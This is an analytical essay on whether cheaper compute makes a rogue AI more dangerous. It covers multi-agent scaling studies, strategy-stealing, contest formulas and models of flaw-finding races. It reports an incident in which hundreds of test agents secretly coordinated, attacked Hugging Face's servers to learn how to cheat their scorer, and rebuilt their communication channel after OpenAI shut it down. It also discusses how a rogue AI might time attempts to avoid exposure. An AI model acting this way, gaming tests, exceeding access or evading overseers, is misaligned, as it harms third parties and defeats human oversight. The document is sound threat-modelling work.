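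*Agensh* (Zhan, Song et al., 2026), a Microsoft Research study, tested much larger groups, though on ordinary programming. Agents had six hours to rebuild a complex program from scratch without internet access. They chose their own subtasks, shared their findings and merged their work without a central manager. On five very hard programs, the average share of tests passed rose from 19.3% with one agent to 20.7% with 8, 26.5% with 32 and 28.8% with 128. One of these programs, the document converter pandoc, was also tested with up to 1,024 agents, and its pass rate rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024.

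If we treat the share of tests passed as a chance of success, these results imply a β of about 0.026 for the five programs and 0.056 for pandoc, close to the range for SEC-Bench Pro. The critical population in the example would then be about 1,500 or 130, respectively. However, passing 55% of the tests is partial progress on one job, while an attempt to take over a computer may gain nothing unless every step works. Also, nobody was trying to stop the agents from rebuilding pandoc.

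Larger groups also reached the same level sooner. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests at the half-hour check, while 32 agents took an hour and 8 took an hour and a half. A single agent hadn't reached that level after two hours. A rogue AI that had to finish before defenders noticed could therefore benefit from more copies even if its final success rate hardly changed.

Zhan and colleagues kept the time limit the same, so larger groups could use much more compute in total. That resembles the situation of a rogue AI whose chips can run more copies every year. Their results don't show whether the AI should use a given amount of compute to run many agents or to run a few for longer.

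*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with teams of agents at equal compute, across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The results depended mainly on the task. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On planning tasks where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. Splitting the compute left each agent with less of it for reasoning, and agents lost information when they summarised their work for one another.

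Searching thousands of systems for a weakness can probably be split among agents about as well as the financial task. Working through a single well-protected network may be more like the planning task, which is hard to split, and a rogue AI that needed to do both would be held back by the work on the single network.

Working in groups can also amplify errors. Kim and colleagues found that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently, compared with 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked their work. They also found that extra agents tended to make results worse once a single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. A team would have more room to help in Crawley and Tanaka's example, where a single agent succeeds 10% of the time. As models improve, a rogue AI might need fewer agents and benefit less from each extra one.

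Other studies show that the best use of compute changes with the budget. *PACE* (2026) reanalyses a comparison of single agents with teams that debated the answers to multi-step reasoning questions. When both had the same number of thinking tokens, single agents did slightly better at budgets of 500 to 10,000 tokens. Teams did better at 100 tokens, but a budget that small cut off the reasoning of both.

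*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tracked agents on four benchmarks as they used from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Their solutions kept improving, but in the later part of that range they improved at most in proportion to the logarithm of the tokens used, the same pattern AISI found on cyber tasks. Past a certain point, starting separate sessions brought larger gains than continuing the same one. A rogue AI with a growing supply of tokens would therefore eventually have reason to run more copies, although those copies wouldn't need to cooperate.

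β probably would not stay constant from 16 agents to thousands. *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) describes an earlier system that supported more than a thousand cooperating agents. According to *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), that system's performance followed a logistic curve, rising steeply and then flattening out. This is closer to the levelling-off case than to the main model. Gains also slowed on pandoc, where going from 128 to 1,024 agents added only four percentage points. That slowdown is smaller than it looks, because the number of agents grew eightfold in this step and 128-fold in the earlier one.

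### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents cooperated on a real attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test the cyber abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with some safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 joined the attack.

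Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they were looking for a way to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents organised themselves quickly. More than 50 found the board within a few hours of the first message. One agent became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all work assignments while it was active, and the agents it directed often delegated parts of the work. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but would give the group useful information. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

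METR concluded that the group reached several milestones that even very long-lived agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. This is good evidence for the assumption that cooperation can increase what a group of agents achieves in cyberattacks. It doesn't give a value for β, because nobody ran the same attack with 10 or 100 agents. The agents also duplicated work and got into conflicts, and METR found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped them and how much distracted them. The agents hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer by the end of the investigated period.

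Cooperation was also hard to stop. Agents had used an earlier message board since May. OpenAI took the system hosting it offline on July 5 and restricted what agents could do there, but by July 8 the agents had found another way to communicate. The research model had gone through training while the earlier board existed, which may have made it quicker to try again.

The incident is much weaker evidence of self-sustaining growth. The population grew from one agent to about 1,200 by Crawley and Tanaka's definition, which counts the recruitment of AI systems that are already running. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) offers a model that fits this kind of growth more closely, treating rogue behaviour as an infection that spreads between running agents through what they read, while their parameters stay the same. In such a model, the spread can be fast but needs a supply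 of agents that someone else has started.

OpenAI provided that supply. The agents ran on its compute, and the board gained members when OpenAI launched new batches on July 10 and 11. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply around the start of July 12, when many runs ended, including those of all the main coordinators METR had identified. The agents ran some code on outside systems, but to replace lost agents without OpenAI, they would have needed outside chips that could run a model and a way to keep using them.

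The losses in the incident are also a poor guide to μ. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on July 19 and began containment the next day, a week after most of the runs had ended. Agents trying to survive might have hidden better than these did, but they would also have faced defenders trying to shut them down.

Crawley and Tanaka propose that developers measure these quantities directly, by gradually increasing the number of agents in controlled environments and re-estimating the critical population for each new model. They call this *population pacing*. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results on cyber tasks cover groups of at most 16 agents.

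## Contests decided by the ratio of compute

Many harms would require a rogue AI to beat an opponent. If the outcome depends only on the ratio of the two sides' resources, cheaper inference for everyone doesn't help the rogue AI.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

The best-known version of this argument is in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In his example, unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with people's, controls 1% of the world's resources, and humans control the other 99%. He assumes that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could use an analogous one. If the AI gets rich by trading, the humans' own AIs can trade in the same way and earn money for the humans. The humans are in effect 99 groups, each as strong as the AI, so they should end up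 with about 99% of the influence. Making everyone's resources ten times as productive doesn't change these shares, because each group gains as much as the AI.

Jessica Taylor proved the underlying theorem in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action and receives a share of a prize, and the shares always add up to 1. The game is symmetric if two players who swapped actions would also swap shares. Taylor showed that in a symmetric game, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k, given the other side's strategy. With k = 100, 99% of the players can secure an expected 99% of the prize.

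In the proof, the majority splits into 99 groups, each the size of the minority, and each group independently follows the minority's strategy. All 100 groups then have the same expected share, and the shares can't add up to more than 100%, so the minority can expect at most 1%. The majority doesn't have to coordinate better than the minority, because each group only has to coordinate internally.

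A minority has no such guarantee. Taylor also describes games in which a majority can take nearly everything. For example, the prize might go to whoever picks the most popular of many options. The majority secretly agrees on one at random, and outsiders can only guess. Christiano similarly argues that in the real world, a majority can often stop a minority from doing something bad instead of copying it.

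The theorem requires the majority to know the minority's strategy, which a rogue AI would presumably hide. Taylor adds that copying is harder in practice than in the game, because the best way to gain resources depends on circumstances such as location. In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai worried about long-term strategies that humans and their AIs couldn't observe or understand. Christiano replied that the humans' AIs wouldn't have to observe anything, because they could use the same planning procedure the unaligned AI had used to find its strategy.

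That reply works only if people have AIs that are as capable as the rogue one and on their side. Christiano considers a failure to align AI the most important way his assumption could break down. If people can't trust the AIs that run on their chips, they don't really control 99% of the compute.

### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mining is a contest in which only a miner's share of the total computing power counts. Miners search by brute force for a number that lets them add the next block of transactions, and the first to find one collects a reward. About every two weeks, the Bitcoin software adjusts the difficulty so that the miners together find a block every ten minutes on average.

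A miner with 1% of the computing power can expect 1.44 blocks a day. If everyone's machines become ten times as fast, blocks come faster for a short while, but then the difficulty rises and the miner is back to 1.44. A miner who keeps the old machines while the rest of the network becomes ten times as fast drops to about 0.14.

Faster computers eventually made the brute-force search for a DES key easy. Bitcoin's designers avoided this problem by making the difficulty of mining adjust automatically to the miners' total computing power, and no miner can opt out of the adjustment. Hardly any defence against a cyberattack has an automatic, compulsory adjustment like this.

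A Bitcoin miner with more than half of the computing power can also earn more than its share. It could reject everyone else's blocks and eventually collect all of the rewards, much like the majority in Taylor's guessing game.

### Two formulas for the chance of winning

Economists describe contests like these with a *contest success function*, a formula that turns two sides' efforts into each side's chance of winning or share of the prize. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, applied the idea to military combat, election campaigns, lawsuits and sibling rivalry. Economists who studied competition for political favours had usually assumed that success depended on the ratio of the two sides' efforts. Hirshleifer compared this with a version in which success depends on the difference between them.

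Let R be the rogue AI's effort and D the defenders'. The simplest ratio form is

chance that the rogue AI wins = R / (R + D)

If both efforts grow by the same factor, the factor cancels out. A common difference form is

chance that the rogue AI wins = 1 / (1 + exp(k(D − R)))

where k sets how sharply the chance responds to the gap. Here equal growth widens the gap, which hurts the smaller side. With k = 0.02, the two forms give these results:

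| Growth on both sides | R | D | Ratio form | Difference form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99 | 1% | 12.3% |
| Twofold | 2 | 198 | 1% | 1.9% |
| Fourfold | 4 | 396 | 1% | 0.04% |

In the difference form, if the defenders doubled their effort, the rogue AI would have to raise its own from 1 to 100 to keep its 12.3% chance. The threshold elasticity ε is 99 at the starting point, compared with 1 in the ratio form. So if contests with a rogue AI follow the difference form, cheaper inference for everyone makes the world safer.

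The direction of these changes is more informative than the percentages. The difference form absurdly gives a rogue AI with no compute a 12.1% chance of winning, because a gap of 99 is hardly bigger than a gap of 98. Raising k from 0.02 to 0.1 would reduce the 12.3% to 0.006%. The ratio form's percentages also vary a lot in a more general version that raises both efforts to a power m before comparing them. A 1% share then wins 9% of the time at m = 0.5 and 0.01% of the time at m = 2. Equal growth cancels out whatever the value of m, but a 1% share of the compute needn't mean a 1% chance of winning. Neither form allows for contests in which equal growth helps one side at first and the other side later.

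D must also count only the effort that goes into the contest. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), a blog post by a Harvard faculty member, divides compute into three uses: attack, defence, and neutral activities such as making a profit. If the owners of the other 99% devoted only one hundredth of it to stopping the rogue AI, D would be 0.99 against the AI's 1, and the ratio form would give the AI about an even chance. The post therefore calls for a fixed and sufficiently high fraction of compute always to go to safety research, monitoring and mitigation. As long as that fraction holds, growth in everyone's compute does not change the ratio.

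Christiano has a similar worry about how people divide their resources. If an AI with 1% of resources devotes all of them to gaining influence and humans devote only a tenth of theirs, he wouldn't be surprised if the AI ended up with 10% of the influence. The ratio form gives 9.2%. He thinks this would be a one-time advantage, and that the majority might recover what it lost, for instance by taxing savers.

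### Destruction and threats

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* takes an unusually strong version of the relative view. It claims that how much harm an unaligned AI can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's, and that its absolute power doesn't matter. Its example is North Korea, which has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs. North Korea might have ruled the world 200 years ago with its present weapons, but today it is a poor and isolated state.

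North Korea is a good example of why a weak state can't rule a strong world, but it's a less convincing example of the limits on the damage such a state could do. Fifty nuclear bombs could destroy about the same number of cities whether other countries had a hundred bombs or ten thousand. Other countries' strength protects them mainly by deterring North Korea's leaders, but a rogue AI might have no territory or population to lose.

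The author also makes arguments that don't depend on deterrence. Very large attacks may be disproportionately hard, since killing a thousand people in one terrorist attack is much harder than killing the same number in many small ones. Attackers may also be limited by something other than a lack of intelligence. Finally, the author rejects Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, arguing that if aligned superintelligent AIs dominate, they would discover a dangerous technology first and leave time to prepare.

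A forum commenter objected that AI might compress a century of technological progress into five years, and that defenders would have to cope with every lethal technology that resulted. Some defences may be beyond the capability of the civilisation that needs them. If an asteroid had been heading for Earth in 1825, nobody could have stopped it, even though stopping one is possible in principle. A defence can therefore have an absolute threshold of its own, and a 99-to-1 advantage doesn't help defenders who are below it. The blog post's author replied that safety isn't guaranteed, but that defenders should be able to hold off misaligned AIs if they dominate those AIs the way the US dominates North Korea.

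Destruction also violates an assumption of Taylor's theorem. The prize in her games is always worth 1, so whatever one side loses, the other gains (the games are constant-sum, which is equivalent to zero-sum). A side that can destroy the prize has options that nobody else gains from copying.

Christiano lists threats among eleven ways his assumption could fail. If 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another, the 1% might threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, a threat the majority cannot copy. An AI that doesn't need living people could likewise threaten humans with an engineered plague or the loss of the ecosystems they depend on. Christiano had no firm view on how serious a problem such bargaining would be, but could imagine it being a big one.

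Christiano was less worried about recklessness, because he thought it was much easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident. Dai pointed out that some people do want to kill everyone, for example to eliminate suffering, and could build AIs with that goal. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage.

Even when nobody wants destruction, a player willing to risk it can beat an equally strong opponent. A later forum comment shows this with a small game. Players A and B each value their own victory at 3 and mutual loss at 0. A values a victory by B at 2, but B values a victory by A at 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance that both lose. If A passes, B has the same choices, and if B passes too, each has a 50% chance of winning.

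B would press the button, since a 60% chance of winning is worth 1.8 to it and a 50% chance only 1.5. A can predict this, so passing is worth only 1.2 to A, while pressing is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2. A therefore surrenders, although it is no weaker than B, because it cares what happens if B wins. Defenders who wanted to keep the world intact could be in A's position even if they had far more compute than the rogue AI.

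Christiano concluded that the strategy-stealing assumption "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to act on. His argument is about who will have influence in the long run. Humanity could keep 99% of that influence and still suffer a catastrophe along the way, so the argument is better evidence against a takeover by a small rogue AI than against a single terrible attack.

### Many contests at the same odds

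A constant chance of winning each contest isn't a constant total risk. If the rogue AI has a chance p in each of n independent contests, its chance of winning at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the AI has a 1% chance of winning each contest, it has a 9.6% chance of winning at least one of ten and a 63% chance of winning at least one of a hundred. The ratio form still holds, because both sides put the same effort into each contest and only the number of contests changes. To keep the total risk at 9.6% over a hundred contests, the defenders would have to use about 1,000 times as much compute as the AI in each one, instead of 99 times as much.

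How soon the number of contests might grow that much depends on the kind of slice the rogue AI holds. On the middle estimates given earlier, an AI that kept 1% of the world's growing stock of compute could do about 12 times as much work each year as the year before. If it used all of the gain for new attempts, it would go from ten contests a year to a hundred in about 11 months.

If an AI's chips are fixed, growth in the world's compute can cancel the gain from more attempts. At f = 3, the AI could enter 30 contests a year instead of ten. But if the world's compute grew 3.3-fold over the same year and the defenders' effort kept pace, its chance of winning each contest would fall from 1% to about 0.3%. It would then expect 0.09 successes a year instead of 0.10. With Dean's slower growth of 2.25-fold, it would expect 0.13. For an AI that can't get new chips, repeated attempts raise the total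 risk only if efficiency grows faster than the stock of hardware.

The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. If the AI fails because it lacks an essential skill, the hundredth attempt will probably fail for the same reason as the first. The 63% figure is more plausible where luck or differences between targets decide each contest.

A failed attempt can expose the attacker. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* makes this argument about people who try to misuse AI models. An attacker has to succeed just once if the only safeguard is that the model refuses harmful requests, but has to avoid detection in every query if the developer also looks for suspicious use.

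The same reasoning applies to a rogue AI. In the table below, each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, and some chance of exposing the AI so badly that defenders shut it down for good:

| Attempts, one after another | No risk of exposure | 1% risk per attempt | 5% risk per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 17% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 50% | 17% |

If each attempt carries some risk q of exposing the AI, its total chance of success levels off at p/(p + q), where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. When q is 5%, the AI gains almost nothing from attempts beyond the first hundred, however cheap inference becomes. Defenders who can't make each attempt any harder could still keep the AI's total chance of success low by getting better at catching it when it fails.

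A rogue AI could try to get around this limit by making all its attempts at once, so that defenders who catch one are too late to stop the others. It could run more copies at the same time if inference took less compute. But a hundred simultaneous attacks are easier to notice than one, and defenders who realise the attacks are connected might block the rest.

Sometimes the number of contests is limited for reasons unrelated to compute. Countries hold elections on a schedule, and the Bitcoin software allows about 144 blocks a day however fast the machines are. There may be only a few targets whose loss would be catastrophic. Other attempts use up something that inference can't produce, such as laboratory materials. In these cases, a constant chance per contest keeps the total risk roughly constant, and the argument from relative shares works well. The argument is weakest when targets are plentiful,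 attempts require few resources, failures go unnoticed and one success is enough.

### The compute penalty

A rogue AI that keeps losing contests can try again only if it survives. In a forum discussion of autonomous replication, one participant argued that rogue agents would face a "huge compute penalty" and would have to be very good at replicating or improving themselves to keep up with AI companies, unless the companies slowed down a lot. But the participant expected that a world able to coordinate on such a slowdown could also coordinate on massively throttling rogue agents.

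Another participant conceded most of this. Without a slowdown or similar obstacle, they would be surprised if rogue agents could compete with legitimate actors that had many more chips, and they thought the world could certainly limit the agents' scale. But they thought fully shutting down roughly human-level rogue AIs might be difficult even with a concerted effort, as governments have found with insurgent groups and hacker networks. The participant explicitly didn't claim that rogue agents could get 5% of the world's chips, or that the skills the agents needed to survive would be enough for a takeover or serious damage.

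The two positions are compatible. To keep up with AI companies, a rogue AI would need enough compute relative to theirs, and the compute penalty is a strong reason to think it would fall short. Its survival depends much less on the ratio, because defenders with a thousand times as much compute may still miss one small group of copies, and that group can make further attempts.

The first participant pointed out, however, that the more labour rogue agents have, the easier they are to detect and shut down. An AI that used cheaper inference to run as many copies as possible might therefore have less time to use them, and a cautious AI might leave much of its capacity idle.

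A third view in the discussion was that rogue AIs could do harm without winning anything. According to one comment, having quite powerful AIs at large might make a serious effort to slow down AI development 20% less likely to work, though the figure is a guess. This kind of harm requires only that the rogue AIs exist and that governments can't get rid of them.

### When the share itself grows

So far this section has taken the starting share as given. In EleutherAI's model of AI governability, the share changes as AI systems help to build their successors. Uncooperative systems, roughly those that undermine human oversight, start with 5% of the AI labour that builds new AI, and the model puts the danger line at 10%. It assumes that cooperative and uncooperative systems are equally good at reproducing themselves, which EleutherAI justifies partly with Christiano's strategy-stealing argument.

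Even so, the uncooperative share rises to about 25% in the central case because of what EleutherAI calls leakage. Cooperative systems and people sometimes produce uncooperative AI by accident, through oversights or a poor understanding of what they are building, while uncooperative systems rarely produce cooperative AI by accident. The share passes 10% about 1.4 years after AI labour starts to contribute as much to AI development as human labour does.

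The model measures time by the growth of AI labour, so faster growth leads to the same final share sooner. In that respect, only relative shares matter, as in Bitcoin mining. But in the model, a 95% majority may not stay at 95%, even if both sides have equally good strategies.

The 25% figure is very uncertain. EleutherAI's model assumes that all AI misbehaviour tends to reproduce itself in later systems, which EleutherAI says isn't true today. If only a fraction of misbehaviour ever does, the uncooperative share stays small. Halving the leakage would keep that share just under 10% in EleutherAI's calculations. The model also covers AI that works inside the development process, where leakage can keep adding to the uncooperative side. Leakage wouldn't add to the side of a rogue AI on stolen chips unless the AI could influence how companies train their models. But the defenders' own AIs come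 out of the development process, so leakage could shrink the defenders' side of the ratio without the rogue AI doing anything.

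## What happens when attack and defence grow by the same factor

In some contests, equal growth helps the attacker at first and the defender later. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that ground invasions and the search for software flaws both follow this pattern, which it calls *offensive-then-defensive scaling*. If this is right, a rogue AI with a constant share of the world's compute could become dangerous as inference gets cheaper, then lose its advantage as inference gets cheaper still.

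### Measuring the balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe write the attacker's expected success as F(A, D), where A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's. They allow investment to mean money, troops or capability. If it means capability, a better tool counts as a larger investment, so an efficiency gain that reaches everyone multiplies A and D by the same factor.

They measure the balance in two ways:

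- ratio-for-success = D ÷ (the smallest A that gives the attacker a chosen level of success)
- success-from-a-ratio = F(D/R, D), where the defender always invests R times as much as the attacker

For a rogue AI with 1% of the effort, R is 99. Scaling is offensive by a given measure if that measure rises as D grows, and defensive if it falls. Under some earlier definitions, the balance is constant, so an attacker who needs $3 million against $1 million of defence would need $6 million against $2 million. This assumes a threshold elasticity ε of exactly 1. The ratio-for-success rises with D when ε is below 1 and falls when ε is above 1.

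### Invading across a border

In the invasion model, a defender has to hold a line with N points and doesn't know where the attack will come, so its best option is to spread its troops evenly. The attacker masses its troops at a few points, up to the largest force that fits at each one. It breaks through wherever it outnumbers the defenders by a factor of B, and its success is measured by how many of its troops get past the line.

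Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with ten points and B = 2, measuring troops in units of the largest force that fits at one point. If each side has one unit, their formula gives 0.8 units of the attacker's troops getting past the line. This rises to 1.2 with two or three units each, then falls to 0.8 with four and zero with five. With five units, the defender has half a unit at every point, and the attacker can't fit more than twice that at any of them.

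An attacker with 1% of the troops would never get through this line, because even its whole force at one point would be too small. By the same formula, it would need a line with more than 198 points. A very small attacker therefore depends on the defender having many points to cover, and the world's software has more of them than most borders do.

The model leaves out reinforcements and treats every point as equally easy to defend. Garfinkel and Dafoe checked several more realistic versions and found that the basic mechanism still worked. They also mention the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany went around in 1940. France hadn't extended the line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, so the defence might have done better if both sides had had twice the resources.

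### Searching for software flaws

The software model concerns *zero days*, flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Both sides search the same system, which has N flaws, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. As long as neither side has found everything, the attacker can expect to hold

A × (N − D) / N

zero days. With ten flaws and equal effort, that is 0.9 zero days at one unit each, 2.5 at five units, 0.9 again at nine and none at ten. Two people who each find one flaw out of ten have probably found different ones. If each finds nine, there is hardly anything left that only one of them knows.

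The defender has an advantage on each flaw, because a flaw that both sides find is useless to the attacker. That advantage matters little until the defender has found a large share of all the flaws.

### A rogue AI with 1% of the search effort

The following example is an illustration and doesn't come from the literature. A system has 10,000 flaws. The rogue AI makes an effort x and finds each flaw with a chance of 1 − e^(−x). The defenders make 99 times the effort, find each flaw with a chance of 1 − e^(−99x), and fix whatever they find at once. The number of flaws that only the rogue AI holds is then

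10,000 × (1 − e^(−x)) × e^(−99x)

| Effort x | Flaws the rogue AI finds | Share the defenders find and fix | Flaws only the rogue AI holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 9% | 9 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 63% | 37 |
| 0.03 | 296 | 95% | 15 |
| 0.065 | 629 | 99.8% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 952 | 99.995% | 0.05 |

If one usable flaw is enough to cause the harm, the rogue AI reaches the threshold near x = 0.0001 and falls back below it near x = 0.065. Between those points, both sides' efforts grow about 640-fold while the ratio between them stays at 99 to 1. At f = 10, the rogue AI stays above the threshold for about 2.8 years. If it keeps its share of a growing stock of chips, it stays above the threshold for 2.6 years, using the earlier middle estimate of 12-fold growth a year.

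In this example ε roughly equals the defenders' effort, 99x. It is about 0.01 when the window opens, so the threshold is almost purely absolute. Then ε passes 1 at the peak and is above 6 when the window closes. The same system can therefore fit the argument from absolute thresholds in one year and the argument from relative shares a few years later.

A rogue AI that can't get new chips does worse. Suppose everyone's efficiency triples every year, and so does the defenders' hardware. Starting from the same point, the rogue AI would hold about four flaws at its peak instead of 37, and the window would close after 2.6 years.

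### When both sides find the same flaws

The example assumes that the two sides' discoveries are independent. Garfinkel and Dafoe pointed out that two sides using automated tools might find the same flaws more often than human researchers do, which would favour the defender.

Recent tests of AI agents support this. *PROBE* (2026) found that the bugs found by repeated runs of GPT-5.6 Luna overlapped with each other more than with a set of bugs found by people, by a median factor of 6.3 across 28 types of bug. Different models also tended to find and miss the same bugs. If all nine Luna runs found a bug, another model had an 87% chance of finding it, compared with 5% if none of them did.

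The overlap is far from complete, though. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can rediscover 95 known flaws. A single pass found, on average, 68% of the flaws that the same model found in four passes. Four passes by the best model found 65 flaws, while one pass by each of the four leading models would be expected to find 68, so a rogue AI could gain a little by searching with a model that few defenders use. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from a company that sells a code scanner, 85% of the flaws that both the models and the scanner reported turned up in all five identical runs. Nearly half of the models' other findings turned up in only one run, though some of those may be false alarms.

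A large gap in ability further reduces the overlap between the flaws each side finds. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three other models 18 attempts each at six flaws linked to Claude Mythos. GPT-5.5 found the right flaw in five attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 in one and Kimi K2 in none. If the defenders have the better model, they can find flaws that the rogue AI can't. A stolen frontier model would have the same advantage over defenders with older models.

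Overlap can also make the window longer. Often two searchers find the same flaws because some flaws are easier for everyone. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 flaws are about 90 times as easy to find as the rest, with the same average as before:

| Effort x | Flaws only the rogue AI holds, equal difficulty | Flaws only the rogue AI holds, mixed difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 37 | 8 |
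| 0.1 | 0.05 | 33 |

The defenders quickly remove the easy flaws, so the rogue AI holds fewer at first. But the hard flaws last much longer, and the window closes only near x = 0.64. At f = 10, the window stays open for 3.8 years instead of 2.8.

### New flaws in new code

Both models also assume that nobody adds new flaws, but real software changes constantly, and AI now writes much of it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites an analysis by Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to produce "a larger number of more complex products to defend", though it may also help people design safer ones.

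Suppose V new flaws appear each year, the rogue AI finds any given flaw at a rate of a per year, and the defenders find it at a rate of d. The rogue AI gets there first for

V × a / (a + d)

flaws a year, and keeps each one for an average of 1/d years before the defenders find it too. With 99 times the effort on the defenders' side, the rogue AI is first to 1% of new flaws however fast both sides work. Here is what happens if the defenders initially take a year on average to find a flaw:

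| Change | New flaws a year | Rogue AI finds first, per year | Average time until the fix | Held at any one time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10 | 1 year | 10 |
| Both sides search 10 times as fast | 1,000 | 10 | 5 weeks | 1 |
| Both sides search 100 times as fast | 1,000 | 10 | 4 days | 0.1 |
| Search and new code both grow tenfold | 10,000 | 100 | 5 weeks | 10 |

If an attack requires months of preparation using the same flaw, faster searching on both sides still lets defenders find and fix the flaw before the attack is ready. If an attack takes an hour, the rogue AI still gets ten chances a year. If the amount of new code grows as fast as the ability to search it, the rogue AI always has ten flaws it can use, and its opportunity to attack never ends.

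Some new code may be hard to attack. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026) discusses programs that AI writes for a single person or organisation. Outsiders usually can't see the code, and they have little time to find a flaw in a program that someone uses once and deletes. But many such programs will stay on networks for years, and attackers can study any that end up in shared libraries. Developers could also search new code for flaws before they release it, which would leave fewer for attackers to find.

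Two recent mathematical models cover equal AI gains in attack and defence when new flaws appear at a steady rate. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) treats unpatched flaws as a queue that shrinks when someone patches or exploits one. In its example, five flaws appear per unit of time and attackers exploit 2.06 of them. If AI makes flaws appear four times as fast and speeds up both exploitation and patching fourfold, the average backlog doesn't change, but attackers exploit 8.24 flaws per unit of time, because there are four times as many flaws and each still has a 41% chance of being exploited. If patching doesn't speed up, attackers exploit 13.23 flaws per unit of time, or 66% of them.

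Yun and colleagues tested the queue model against more than 4,000 real flaws in open-source software, and it closely reproduced the size of the backlog. This supports the general approach, but the fourfold speed-ups are assumptions.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) also models attackers who attract more attackers to the same flaw. The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the number of attackers grows at a lower rate than those at which defenders find flaws and work through the patching queue. In the main example, attackers grow at a rate of 0.15, against 0.25 for finding and 0.20 for patching, and each flaw is exploited 34 times on average. When AI doubles both sides' abilities, the attackers' growth rate rises to 0.55, but the rate of finding rises only to 0.50. The average becomes infinite because a few flaws that go unnoticed for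 a very long time attract enormous numbers of attacks.

This result depends on which rates AI speeds up. Cosandal and colleagues double the rate at which attackers arrive, but don't change how fast each one carries out its exploit and leaves. If that speed doubles too, their formula gives an average of 6.6 exploits per flaw, down from the original 34. If new flaws also appear twice as fast, the average returns to 34, because every rate has doubled. So "equal growth" can make a flaw much more dangerous, much less dangerous or neither, and nobody has measured which rates AI changes.

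### Harms that take several flaws

An attack often needs more than one flaw. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, exploited four zero days in Windows. If a harm required four flaws at once in the 10,000-flaw example, the window would last about 2.1 years at f = 10 instead of 2.8. The rogue AI could not cause a harm that required 40 at any level of effort, because it never holds more than about 37 on average.

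The height of that peak depends on the rogue AI's share of the effort, and for small shares it is roughly 37% of the share multiplied by the number of flaws. A rogue AI with 0.1% of the effort would therefore hold at most about four flaws, and below about 0.03% the expected number never reaches one. Whether there is a window depends on the share, while the absolute amount of effort affects only when it opens and closes.

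Only effort spent on the target counts, so an AI with a tiny share of the world's compute could still do a large share of the searching for flaws in an obscure program that few defenders look at.

### Defences that never catch up

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together guarantee the pattern of early offensive and later defensive gains:

- A defender who fully covers a point of attack is safe there.
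- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can probably get through somewhere.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it succeeds at one.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition. If each interceptor has a 5% chance of hitting its target and the defender fires 99 at every missile, about 0.6% of missiles get through. On average, 0.6 missiles hit out of a hundred and six out of a thousand, so equal growth always helps the attacker. To reverse this, the defender would have to fill the air around the target with interceptors, which would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe are far from certain, but they think swarms of defensive drones might manage it, since drones can hover and coordinate.

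A software system with an unlimited number of flaws would behave like missile defence. One forum commenter who had simulated attackers and defenders searching a grid expected that larger budgets would always help the attackers on an infinite grid, because the defenders would almost never check the same squares as the attackers.

An economist's informal notes from 2025 make a related distinction between fixing security holes and monitoring them. If defenders can fix each hole they find, better searching eventually leaves none. But if they can only monitor the holes, and not all of them, better searching gives the attacker more to choose from. Many old industrial devices can't be updated, so their owners can only monitor the holes.

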